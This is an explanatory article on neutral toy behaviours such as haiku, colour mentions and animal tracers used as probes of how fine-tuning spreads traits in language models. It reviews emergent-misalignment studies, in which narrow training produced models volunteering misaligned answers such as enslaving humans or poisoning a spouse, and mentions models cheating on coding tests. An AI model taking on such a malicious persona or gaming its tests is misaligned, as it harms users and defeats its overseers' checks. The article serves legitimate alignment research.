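# Neutral Toy Behaviours as Probes of How Fine-Tuning Transfers Traits

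## Fine-tuning, traits and the need for a neutral comparison

A neutral toy behaviour is a harmless, arbitrary habit, such as answering only in haiku or mentioning the colour blue in every reply, that researchers train into a language model to see where it appears afterwards. Such habits are useful because they do not suggest that the speaker is wicked or stupid. The best-known experiments on how traits spread used bad behaviour, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result comes from the training and how much from what the model had already absorbed about bad characters.

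### How a model picks up a habit

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers set the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, by making it predict enormous amounts of human writing. To predict novels, speeches and forum quarrels well, the model has to imitate the people in them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call these characters personas. To make a chatbot, developers then format text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and train the model further until the Assistant's lines are helpful. The Assistant is the persona users meet by default.

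Fine-tuning is further training of this kind on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs questions with answers that show the desired trait, and training adjusts the parameters to make each token of those answers more probable. This takes surprisingly little data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used 5,400 pairs per subject, went through them once, and scored the model only on the answers.

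Adjusting every parameter takes a lot of computing resources, so many experimenters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The model then uses W + sBA in place of W, where s is a fixed scaling factor. The rank is the narrow dimension that B and A share. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning would adjust almost 17 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 32, which Vetter and colleagues used, trains about 262,000.

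A model can answer the same question differently each time, so to test whether a trait took hold, researchers sample many answers and report the share that show it, called the expression rate. Simple rules can detect some traits. For example, a text search can find a colour word, and a short script can check for three lines of roughly five, seven and five syllables. Vaguer traits need a judge model, a second language model that grades each answer against written instructions. For a model that steers conversations towards otters, *Story Imprinting* (2026) has the judge score each conversation from 1 to 10 and counts those that score 5 or more, so a single passing mention of otters is not enough. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, let their judge mark an answer as "degenerate" instead of deciding whether it shows the trait, and they discard any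 evaluation in which a quarter or more of the answers are gibberish. Without a check like this, a broken model can be mistaken for one whose traits have changed. Researchers choose these cut-offs, and rates from two different judges are not directly comparable.

### Insecure code and a malicious Assistant

Much of this research tries to explain a puzzling result that Jan Betley and colleagues found by accident. They had fine-tuned models to write insecure code, which hackers can exploit, to learn whether a model could describe its own new behaviour. The model could more or less do this. But as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts, the model also rated its own alignment with human values at 40 out of 100, and the team decided to check whether that rating was accurate.

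The dataset held 6,000 requests for simple code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The team had stripped out comments and inspected variable names to avoid revealing the flaw. The training was meant to make OpenAI's GPT-4o write insecure code, and afterwards it did so more than 80% of the time, according to a Japanese press summary, Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026). The model also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selection of eight questions unrelated to code, such as what to do when bored or what it would do as ruler of the world. These answers included saying that humans should be enslaved and suggesting antifreeze in a tiresome husband's muffins. The original model's rate was 0%. On a larger group of questions, which the team had fixed in advance, the trained model's rate was 5.9%. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment,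 and *Nature* published the study in January 2026.

A fine-tuned model differs from its original in many ways at once, so the finding depends heavily on its controls, which are comparison models trained in the same way without the suspected cause. One control used the same requests with secure code as the answers. It showed no misalignment, which rules out coding tasks as such, the wording of the requests, and fine-tuning itself as the cause. A second control, which the team called educational-insecure, kept the insecure answers word for word but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Misalignment again stayed near zero. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and it mattered that the user had not asked for it.

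That second control also addresses an objection about vocabulary. In the *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* article, a referee suspected that insecure code is full of words like "exploit", "kill" and "payload". The team replied that "exploit" and "kill" never occur in the dataset, that "payload" occurs five times in 6,000 rows, and that the educational models had trained on the same code.

To test whether the training had simply removed the model's safeguards, the team compared it with a jailbroken model, one fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Evans (2025), a co-author, says in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that the insecure-code model, unlike the jailbroken one, still refused most harmful requests but volunteered malicious answers to innocent ones. The effect does not depend on safety training either, since it also appears in base models, which have had only pretraining. However,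 the team had to put its questions into a coding template to get usable answers from the base models, and the referee thought this too close to the training data to count. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) provides cleaner evidence from a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse anything, using questions in ordinary language and a stricter judge. It also reports the effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, but not after training on correct advice about the same subjects.

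Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposed that LoRA itself contributes to the effect, because such a constrained update can change a model's whole personality more easily than it can teach a narrow skill. Cundy reported that misalignment peaked at intermediate ranks, around 50. LoRA's constraints may explain some of the variation in the size of the effect, but they can hardly be the underlying cause, since *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect both under full fine-tuning and with a single rank-1 adapter.

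Later evidence supports the educational control less well than the secure one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained the newer GPT-4.1 on the educational data, then placed the test questions inside a teaching request like those in training. The misalignment rate rose from near zero to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the request, and the rate for GPT-4o trained on the educational data barely changed (0.3%). For GPT-4.1 at least, the stated good purpose confined the misalignment to prompts that resemble the training data rather than preventing it, a pattern called conditionalization. A near-zero rate on ordinary questions is therefore weaker evidence that a model is aligned than it seemed in 2025.

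### Training as the choice of a character

Marks and colleagues use what they call the persona selection model to explain why fine-tuning on bad code could lead a model to talk about enslaving humanity. They do not claim to have invented the idea, but theirs is the explanation that has most influenced work with neutral behaviours. On this account, a model learns many characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning shifts weight towards those who would plausibly have given the answers in the new data. To predict the effect of a training pair, one asks what sort of character would give that answer to that question, and expects the Assistant to become a little more like that character.

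Bayes' rule gives the idea a compact form:

P(character | question, answer) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | question, character)

Suppose, using an invented figure, that malicious programmers leave unannounced security holes ten times as often as conscientious ones. Each example of insecure code then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by ten. If a teacher has asked for the holes, both kinds of programmer will supply them, so the example hardly changes the odds. Secure code lowers the odds slightly. This calculation reproduces the pattern of the original controls rather well, though nobody thinks the training algorithm literally performs it. It does not explain why the model's behaviour should also change outside coding, since a character who is malicious only about code would fit the data equally well. Evans's answer is that all the examples push the model in the same direction,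 and nothing in the dataset rewards it for staying decent elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the activity into separate features that people can often interpret. One feature that had grown stronger responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary pretraining text. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models removed them. Vetter and colleagues repeated the experiment on four open models. Amplifying a single feature made 62% of one model's answers misaligned, compared with a maximum of 35% from fine-tuning. Amplifying randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

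Their next experiment fits the theory less well. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, found many villains and stories of domination, and fine-tuned models on them. This did not reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. A defender of persona selection could fairly reply that a story about a villain is not something the Assistant says, so it is little evidence of the Assistant's character. But Vetter and colleagues could not rule out the more mundane possibility that something in the model-written phrasing caused the misalignment.

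Other explanations are still possible. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that fine-tuning breaks the restraints developers have placed on a model and exposes its default behaviour. The results from models without safety training count against this, as do the insecure-code model's remaining refusals. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi thinks that the model learns to do whatever is wrong because it is wrong, without adopting a particular persona. This is harder to distinguish from persona selection, but the difference hardly matters here, because on either account the outcome depends on what the model already associated with insecure code.

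### Two questions in one measurement

It is hard to study how fine-tuning spreads a trait when the trait is bad behaviour. Researchers want to know whether the trait spreads from one topic or persona to another, and which training choices limit that spread. But the measured rate also depends on what the model already associates with the trait. Malice has many such associations, because pretraining text is full of people who are bad in several ways at once. When misalignment appears far from the fine-tuning data, researchers cannot tell from the rate alone whether fine-tuning spread it there or the model had already learned the stereotype.

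Mukherjee and colleagues, without setting out to, show how much this can matter. They trained models to give unsafe advice in one subject, measured how often unsafe advice appeared in others, and did the same for sycophancy, or excessive flattery of the user. Over many training runs the two rates followed a line,

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% about 1). The slope β describes how strongly the behaviour elsewhere rises as the trained behaviour rises. For unsafe advice, updating only the last three layers of the network instead of the first three cut the slope from 0.63 to 0.37 when the training was on medical questions and the test on do-it-yourself ones. For sycophancy the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the flattery turned up in new subjects about as often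 as in the trained one. A researcher who had studied only the first trait would conclude that late layers keep a trait contained. The second trait alone would suggest that the layers are irrelevant. Both traits are loaded, so it is not obvious which result, if either, describes training in general.

Training can spread even morally neutral traits beyond the setting in which they were taught. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company unknowingly rewarded metaphors about goblins and other creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. It gave the reward only under that personality, yet mentions of goblins increased in nearly the same proportion without it. This was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers, but some of those answers were later included in fine-tuning data, so the case doesn't separate the effects of the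 two kinds of training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled version. They fine-tuned models to say "goblin" under 15 different system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The habit spread widely from some prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant", but stayed confined to others. Across goblins and three other behaviours (shorter reasoning, sycophancy and cheating on coding tests), a habit tended to stay narrower the further the training prompt had moved the model from its default persona, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another.

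Haiku and colour mentions are the simplest way to try to separate the two questions. An experimenter can fine-tune one copy of a model on cooking questions answered in haiku and another on the same questions answered in plain prose, then ask both about tax law. If only the first replies in verse, the form has spread from cooking to tax, and there is no obvious stereotype of a dishonest or incompetent haiku writer to explain it. Good and bad characters are about equally likely to write a haiku, so by Bayes' rule a haiku is little evidence of either. A colour mention also fits inside an otherwise normal answer, whereas a haiku limits the whole answer to seventeen syllables, which alone may make it less useful. Such habits are also easy to vary, and *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) takes advantage of this by using an even plainer one, putting the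 final answer in a box.

Neither habit is entirely free of associations. Haiku suggest a playful or literary writer, and blue is associated with sadness and with several political parties. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then also gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century. Even a trait as innocuous as using old bird names can affect other behaviour, so researchers have to test for neutrality rather than assume it.

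## What makes a behaviour neutral and how a probe is built

Anyone who calls a behaviour neutral has to say on which axis, meaning a scale along which characters differ. For example, using old bird names suggests which century a speaker is from, but not whether the speaker is honest. The moral axis, from good to bad, and the intellectual axis, from able to unable, matter most because most fine-tuning experiments measure either how well a model behaves or how well it performs. A behaviour can be neutral on both and still suggest a playful or old-fashioned speaker. This is a problem only if the experiment also measures something associated with being playful or old-fashioned.

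### Neutrality as a likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule makes the definition exact. Take two personas, A and B, from opposite ends of an axis. After a model has trained on an example of some behaviour, the odds of A against B become

P(A | behaviour) / P(B | behaviour) = P(A) / P(B) × P(behaviour | A) / P(behaviour | B)

Here P(A) / P(B) is the prior odds, the model's leaning towards A over B before the example. P(behaviour | A) / P(behaviour | B) is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often A and B would behave this way. If this ratio is 1, the example doesn't change the odds, and the behaviour is neutral between A and B.

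A behaviour can be rare and still be neutral under this definition. If one in a million honest speakers and one in a million dishonest speakers answer in haiku, the ratio is 1. But the ratio is hard to guess for strange behaviours, because nobody can tell one in a million from two in a million by intuition, and that difference would give a ratio of one half.

The likelihoods also depend on the question. A haiku may be neutral when the user asks for dinner ideas, but a conscientious speaker would be unlikely to answer a user with chest pains in haiku, so a haiku there suggests a callous or joking speaker. An experimenter who wants neutral haiku has to choose the questions as carefully as the answers. One rough check is to prompt the untrained model to speak as A and then as B, and compare the probabilities it assigns to the same answer. This can weed out bad candidates, but it can't confirm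 that the remaining ones are neutral, because the comparison depends on the quality of the prompts.

Small departures from 1 can matter, because fine-tuning repeats the behaviour so many times. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is conscientious and not careless, and that each training example has a likelihood ratio of 0.99, a difference no reader would notice. If every example counts as a separate piece of evidence, the ratios multiply, and after 1,000 examples the odds are

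99 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 × 0.000043 ≈ 0.0043,

or about 234 to 1 in favour of the careless persona. The odds would be even after about 457 examples. With a ratio of 0.999, the same 1,000 examples would still leave the odds at 36 to 1 in favour of the conscientious persona.

This calculation gives an upper bound on the shift, because the examples are not fully independent. Once the model has learned that the Assistant answers in haiku, a conscientious writer and a careless one would both produce another haiku, so each further example does little to tell them apart. At the opposite extreme, the whole dataset counts as a single observation, and the odds move only from 99:1 to 98:1. We can't tell from theory where between these extremes a real dataset falls, but it is probably nearer the upper bound when the examples vary in ways that each hint at carelessness, such as a missing warning in one answer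 and a vague instruction in the next. This is a reason to worry more about haiku, which can force such omissions, than about capital letters.

Fine-tuning also resembles Bayesian updating only loosely. Marks and colleagues allow that the model may not always stay in character, and that training can teach the Assistant things no persona from pretraining knew. Training may likewise give the Assistant a new toy habit, instead of selecting a character who already had it, because few speakers in ordinary text mention bees in every reply.

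The mathematical literature is also divided on whether the training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, approximates Bayesian inference. The algorithm adjusts a model's parameters after each small batch of examples to reduce its errors. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that it can approximate Bayesian inference if the step size and batch size are set appropriately. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) argues that the approximation is likely to fail because, in the case the paper solves, the algorithm settles on a vanishingly thin set of parameter values, whereas Bayesian inference would give some probability to all values. Both papers are about parameters, and a theory of personas could be roughly right whichever paper is correct.

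*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that when a model with an ordinary prompt reads text in another character's voice, it assigns low probabilities to the opening words, then higher ones over several dozen tokens. The paper speculatively interprets this as a Bayesian update away from the Assistant. But the model's parameters stay fixed while it reads, whereas fine-tuning changes them. For fine-tuning, the likelihood ratio is more useful for spotting hidden valence in a behaviour than for predicting how far a model will move.

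### What a usable probe needs

A probe is a behaviour that researchers train into a model to see where it turns up. Neutrality alone doesn't make a behaviour a good probe. First, the untrained model should also almost never show it. *Story Imprinting* gives this as the reason for choosing nonsensical traits, since any that the Assistant shows must have come from the training text and not from a side-effect of fine-tuning. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, taught models habits such as naming the owl as their favourite animal, after confirming that the original models showed them 0% of the time. They asked each model ten questions ten times each, so 0% means none out of 100 answers. The true rate could still be as high as about 3%. That uncertainty is acceptable when training raises the rate to 50%, but it is too large for measuring an effect of a few percentage points.

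The base rate also depends on the test questions. Any model will mention blue if the user asks about the sky or the French flag. An experimenter can leave out such questions, or count only mentions that the question did not call for.

It also helps if a simple rule, such as a test for capital letters, can detect the behaviour. This avoids having to choose a judge model and a cut-off, which can change a result a great deal. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes AI misbehaviour in human terms, tested the effect of these choices by rescoring identical answers. On one dataset, the misalignment rate rose from 3.72% to 8.02% when GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge. On another, it was 26.87% or 42.00% depending on whether an alignment score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned.

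In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer in German, in capitals, in Shakespearean English or in rhyming verse. They could check only half of these behaviours by rule, using a language-identification program for German and a short procedure for capitals. Shakespearean English and rhyming verse needed judges. Haiku are easier to check by rule than verse in general, though English spelling is a poor guide to syllables. *HaikuS2S* (2026), a system that replies to spoken questions with spoken haiku, converts each line into speech sounds and counts the vowels.

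A good probe should also leave the rest of the answer unchanged. Otherwise the new habit may directly cause a change in some other trait, with no change in the model's character. *Position* includes a checklist that calls for measuring general ability before and after training and reporting any loss. It also calls for at least one control with a harmless change in the data, to test whether the effect is specific to the mechanism under study. Neutral behaviours are a natural choice for that control.

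Finally, a probe needs an equally harmless alternative behaviour for comparison. Hahm and colleagues used a cat and an eagle as alternatives to the owl. They generated the questions for all three animals from the same prompts and varied only the instructions for the answers. Models learned both alternatives to a rate of 100%. A matched alternative helps to remove drift, the changes in some traits that fine-tuning causes whatever it teaches, which *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found.

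Matching the questions this closely has become common, but the field's most famous control, secure code, is an exception. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment, uses thirteen main datasets, and twelve of them have a control with the same prompts and harmless answers. The insecure-code dataset is the one without such a control, because its secure-code counterpart shares fewer than 5% of its prompts. Since the prompts mostly differ, the absence of misalignment in the secure-code control is weaker evidence that the wording of the requests doesn't cause it.

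Two behaviours that look equivalent can differ in how easy they are to teach. *A Novel Emergence of Meta-Awareness in LLM Fine-Tuning*, a forum post, reports that ten examples were enough to teach GPT-4o to start successive lines with the letters of HELLO. Ten examples that spelled ICANSEE fell far short of teaching the pattern, and a later attempt with 250 also failed until a higher learning rate seemed to fix the problem. The experiment was informal, but it shows a real risk. If half of a dataset had carried HELLO and the other half ICANSEE, a researcher might have concluded that the first half had more influence on the model, when the only difference was that "hello" is a familiar word.

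### Five kinds of probe

Most neutral behaviours in the literature fall into five types. The types differ mainly in where the behaviour can appear and how much of the answer it takes up.

| Type | Examples | Where it can appear | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Capitals, haiku, a boxed final answer | Any answer | Some formats limit what the answer can contain |
| Language | German, Spanish | Any answer | A model may be less able in one language than another |
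| Compulsory mention | A colour, baking, a famous bridge | Any answer | The word has associations, and a forced mention can look confused |
| Preference | A favourite animal or tree | Answers to questions about tastes | It cannot show whether a habit has spread to other subjects |
| Triggered quirk | Talking about bees after the word "don't" | Answers that follow the trigger | The model has to learn the trigger as well as the quirk |

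Formats and languages are convenient because they mark the whole answer and some can be combined, as in a reply written in Spanish and in capitals. However, some are more likely than others to change the content as well. O'Brien and colleagues started from 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives risky medical, financial or sporting advice, and restyled only the assistant's replies. They describe the resulting datasets as differing only in surface form. This is strictly true of the capitals, which a program produced letter by letter. The German came from machine translation, and the verse from a language model that rewrote each answer with high randomness. In their printed example, a parent asks about the safest way to save for college, and the plain answer recommends obscure cryptocurrencies. The rhymed version adds an appeal to "banish all your gloom", which makes the advice pushier.

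The choice of style also affected their findings. They compared two methods of keeping the bad advice from spreading while letting the style through. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an open request for the bad advice. In inoculation midtraining, the model first reads documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, and is then taught the bad advice in that mode. German and Shakespearean English spread about equally well under both methods, but capitals and verse spread less after midtraining than with inoculation prompting, a drawback that a study using only German would have missed.

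The same experiment used compulsory mentions as a control. To test whether the documents worked because of what they taught about misbehaviour, or whether any documents about a special mode would do, the researchers wrote new sets in which the AI relates every question to baking, or to the Golden Gate Bridge, while in the special mode. Another set described an AI that behaves well both in and out of that mode. In supervised fine-tuning, the documents about misbehaviour had cut broad misalignment by about 20 percentage points, and these harmless substitutes cut it by about 13, so roughly two-thirds of the benefit did not depend on any mention of misbehaviour. In reinforcement learning, the harmless documents failed to contain the misalignment, so the subject matter was important there.

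Preferences and triggered quirks leave most conversations unchanged. A model that prefers owls can explain tax law exactly as before, which is ideal for avoiding side effects but useless for testing whether a habit has spread to tax law. A trigger also allows a comparison within a single model, between conversations with and without the trigger. In *Story Imprinting*, fictional helpers talk about bees or crows when someone tells them not to do something, and half of the stories contain no such trigger. If a model trained on these stories mentioned bees whether or not the user had said "don't", it would have learned to talk about bees without learning to do so only in response to the trigger.

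### Haiku and colour mentions put to the test

A haiku is a demanding format. Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) note in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* that the regular Japanese form requires fixed line lengths, a reference to a season and a cutting moment that divides the poem. English versions often drop the season, but seventeen syllables is still only about a dozen words, which is too few to show the steps of a calculation or to add that a medicine is unsafe in pregnancy.

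This could produce false spillover on both axes. A model that normally works through a sum in its visible reply would lose the steps and make more mistakes, lowering its measured ability. A judge might also mark a terse reply about medicines as reckless because the warnings are missing. Neither result would show that the model had taken on a less able or less caring persona. To test for this, researchers could add another control, a copy of the model trained to answer in plain prose of about a dozen words. If it scores as badly as the haiku model, brevity is the likely cause. Test questions with one-word answers would also help, as would a model that reasons at length before its visible reply.

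Haiku may also be hard to teach. Oddi and colleagues tried to fine-tune language models on 37,158 Japanese haiku, but the models memorised patterns from the training poems instead of learning the rules of the form. They then used prompts with a few examples instead, and even then some models kept to the form much more reliably than others. *HaikuS2S* also gets its poems from a prompt, and its fine-tuning on haiku affects only the voice that reads them aloud. No published study appears to have fine-tuned a language model to answer in haiku as a neutral control, so the claim that haiku are neutral is based on argument and on evidence from other kinds of verse.

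Training a model on ordinary poems may make harmful fine-tuning spread further. In *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) gave models further pretraining on 42,700 ordinary poems and then fine-tuned them on harmful medical advice. One model, Qwen3-32B, gave clearly misaligned answers 45.0% of the time on a general test of truthfulness, compared with 13.5% for a copy trained without the poems. The researchers attribute the difference to metaphors, which link one subject to another and so might carry bad advice from medicine into other fields. When they hid the metaphors in the poems from a smaller model, its misalignment rate was between the rates with and without poetry.

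This experiment has a weak baseline. The comparison model had no extra pretraining, so some of the difference may come from the additional training rather than from verse. A copy trained on an equal amount of prose would have helped to settle this. The poems also strengthened the effect of later training on harmful data, which is different from causing misalignment on their own. Still, it would be unwise to assume that verse has no effect when the same dataset contains something harmful. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, found that models fine-tuned on requests for poems became more likely to comply with harmful requests in the same style.

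A colour mention leaves room for the reasoning and the warnings, but it needs to fit the topic. Advice to keep tax receipts in a blue folder is unremarkable, but a paragraph on tax law that suddenly turns to blue curtains suggests a muddled speaker and so favours the unable persona. The colour's own associations are easier to deal with, because an experimenter can train separate copies of the model to mention blue, green and orange. If some other trait changes in only one copy, that colour's associations are the likely reason. If it changes equally in all three, the cause is more likely to be the habit of mentioning colours, or drift.

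Mentioning a colour is also safer than professing a love of it. *Position* reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,000 conversations expressing unpopular tastes in art, music, architecture and colours, with no harmful content. Afterwards, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. The result is little evidence against training a model to mention blue in passing, because colours were only one of the subjects and the tastes were deliberately unpopular. It does suggest caution about training a model to love an unpopular colour.

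The colour is therefore the better probe for measuring side-effects on ability or conduct, while the haiku is more useful for studying how a habit that governs the whole reply spreads from one subject to another. The two would make a poor pair because the haiku reshapes the answer and the colour barely changes it, so a colour is better paired with another colour. The haiku could be paired with a three-line poem of seven, five and seven syllables, which would be about as long but lack the cultural tradition. Its unfamiliarity might make it harder to learn, though, as ICANSEE was.

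### Swapping partners to separate source from word

Partners are most useful when a researcher wants to know which of two sources influenced a model more. Suppose a dataset mixes stories about helpful characters who talk about bees with stories about dismissive characters who talk about crows. After training, the model mentions bees in 40% of its answers and crows in 10%. The helpful characters could have had more influence, or bees could be easier to bring into a conversation.

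A counterbalanced design settles this by training a second model with the words exchanged. *Story Imprinting* does so with real bees-and-crows data, for exactly this reason. The figures here are invented:

| | Bees | Crows |
|---|---|---|
| Source H | 40% (first model) | 30% (second model) |
| Source D | 15% (second model) | 10% (first model) |

Each source has now appeared once with each word, so averaging over the words isolates the effect of the source:

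(40 + 30) / 2 − (15 + 10) / 2 = 35 − 12.5 = 22.5 points

Averaging over the sources isolates the effect of the word:

(40 + 15) / 2 − (30 + 10) / 2 = 27.5 − 20 = 7.5 points

The helpful characters did have more influence, but the effect was smaller than the first model's 30-point gap. That gap was the sum of the source effect and the word effect (22.5 + 7.5). In the second model, the word effect ran in the opposite direction and reduced the gap to 15 points (22.5 − 7.5).

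These two effects do not explain everything in the table. Bees beat crows by 10 points when the helpful characters mention them, but by only 5 when the dismissive characters do. Bees may suit helpful characters better, or the first model may have learned its stories slightly more thoroughly than the second. Four numbers are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Researchers can repeat both training runs several times with different random seeds, because the difference should persist if bees really do suit helpful characters better, but not if it was an accident of one run.

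The difference may also arise because percentages have less room to move near 0% and 100%. On the normal-curve scale that Mukherjee and colleagues used to compare rates, bees lead crows by 0.27 for the helpful characters and 0.25 for the dismissive ones, so the difference almost disappears. Researchers who want to make claims about such a pattern should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

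## Tracing which training text a trait came from

When a fine-tuned model picks up a habit, its training data often contains several possible sources. To help trace how much each source influenced the model, researchers can plant a different arbitrary behaviour, called a tracer, in each part of the data and check which one the model shows afterwards. *Story Imprinting* is the most thorough use of tracers so far. It trained models on stories about people to find out which characters an AI assistant comes to resemble.

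### Bees, crows and two kinds of helper

For each story, the researchers had a language model write a dialogue of eight to ten exchanges between someone who needs advice and someone who might give it, then add third-person narration around the dialogue. To make training data, they wrote a short request for a story about the two people and used the model's story as the Assistant's reply. The request doesn't mention the planted habit.

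In this data, the Assistant narrates stories in which a human character has the habit, but never has it itself. If the Assistant later brings up bees while helping a user choose bathroom tiles, the habit has passed from the character to the storyteller. Because the habit is nonsensical, the researchers write, "we know it came from the content of the stories".

For the main experiment, they fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 8,000 stories. Half feature a friendly helper who gives good advice, and half feature a dismissive character who keeps replies short, hints at having somewhere else to be and never answers the question. In 2,000 stories of each kind, the person asking for help says some version of "don't do X". From then on, the friendly helper includes a fact about bees in every reply, and the dismissive character includes one about crows. A second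 dataset swaps the animals.

To test the result, another language model played a user with an everyday problem, such as planning a barbecue or feeding a puppy. After two ordinary exchanges, it told the Assistant not to do something. The Assistant took up the friendly helper's animal in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%, averaged over both datasets. These figures exclude conversations in which the model wrote a story instead of answering.

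The researchers call this the affinity effect: the Assistant takes up more from characters who resemble it. They found it with four other rivals to the friendly helper:

- a sarcastic helper whose advice is good
- a saboteur who sounds like an expert but gives dangerous instructions
- a peer who works through the problem as an equal
- a polite help-seeker, who talks about the animal after the helper has said "don't"

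The friendly helper's tracer had the higher rate in every comparison. The gap was smallest against the help-seeker, at about 30% to 20%. The help-seeker is also polite but has the user's role in the conversation, so politeness alone does not explain the effect.

The researchers acknowledge that these characters differ in more than one way. For example, a dismissive character says less, so the model sees less text in which that character behaves oddly and may have learned the habit less well.

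### Other personas and other models

The researchers checked this by giving the same fine-tuned models system prompts that asked for different personas. When the prompt made the Assistant dismissive, the order reversed: the dismissive character's animal came up more often than the friendly helper's. The model had therefore learned both habits, and the persona determined which one appeared. A sarcastic prompt also reversed the order in models trained on the sarcastic character. The saboteur and peer prompts had weaker effects, mostly suppressing the friendly helper's habit without bringing out the rival's.

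In another experiment they varied the resemblance. The rival was now a helper that was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended with a sentence in French. System prompts gave the Assistant these three features one at a time and forbade the ones not yet added. As features were added, the rival's animal generally became more common and the friendly helper's less common. With two features the rival's animal was the more common of the two, and with all three the friendly helper's had almost vanished.

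The order in which the marks were added made little difference. In one version the first two marks were French and lists, so the Assistant was still polite and straightforward, yet it favoured the sarcastic character's animal. Resemblance in this experiment therefore includes stylistic details with no moral weight. But the model may partly just be matching text to text, since a reply with a numbered list and a French sentence looks like the rival's lines in the stories.

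Word-matching cannot explain everything, though. In the stories the prohibition never comes in the first message, but when the researchers put it there, the friendly helper's tracer still appeared more often than the rival's, though at lower rates. The affinity effect also appeared with a different trigger and different tracers, in stories where the help-seeker is suddenly rude and one kind of character then talks like a pirate and the other in Shakespearean English. GPT-4.1, trained on the stories with bees and crows, showed the effect for all three rivals the researchers tried (dismissive, sarcastic and saboteur), usually with rates below 50%.

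The most informative replication used a base model, which has had no training as an assistant. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base on the plain stories, without the request or any chat format. They then put sample dialogues before each test conversation to establish a persona. One persona was a helpful, honest AI assistant, which favoured the friendly helper's tracer over all five rivals. The other was Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television. Fred favoured the sarcastic and dismissive characters' tracers over the friendly helper's, but favoured the friendly helper's over the peer's and the help-seeker's. The effect therefore doesn't depend on assistant training. It was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text like that used in pretraining, so a few such stories in a developer's very large dataset might have little influence.

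### What the university experiments found

Once the affinity effect is established, seeing the Assistant take up more from one group of characters than from another is evidence that it resembles the first group more, even in ways nobody would notice from talking to it. *Story Imprinting* applies this reasoning to universities.

The researchers wrote stories in which a helper has a university-branded item, such as a mug or sweatshirt, and left the university's name blank. They filled the blank from a list of either elite universities, such as Harvard and Cambridge, or less selective ones, such as Wichita State and Middle Tennessee State. The university plays no part in the plot. When the other person is confused, helpers from one group start making comparisons to otters, and helpers from the other group to octopuses. A second dataset contains the same stories with the two lists swapped. This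 comparison is much more tightly controlled than the one between friendly and dismissive characters, because only the names differ.

After this training, GPT-4.1 adopted the elite helpers' animal in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' animal in 21.7%. It also adopted the elite helpers' animal more often when the animals were dolphins and elephants, or bees and crows, but the size of the gap was erratic. For dolphins and elephants, the gap was 25 percentage points when the stories had little narration and 3 when they had a lot. For otters and octopuses, more narration widened the gap slightly.

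On Kimi-K2.6, the result depended on the training settings. At a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), the elite helpers' animal led 44.7% to 13.0%. At a rate five times higher, with larger batches, there was no clear difference (26.5% and 23.3%). These second settings produced the 40-point gap between friendly and dismissive characters, so the university effect is real but more fragile than the friendly-dismissive one.

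It is also harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that the model represents the Assistant as similar to people from elite universities, perhaps because both are knowledgeable about technical subjects. They note that ChatGPT often answers MIT when asked where it would have studied. But elite universities are also more famous, and a model may more easily associate a habit with a name that appears often in its training data. Stories about well-known universities that admit most applicants would help separate the effect of fame from that of resemblance to the Assistant. Prestige is another possible explanation, and the researchers have preliminary evidence that a character's social status matters.

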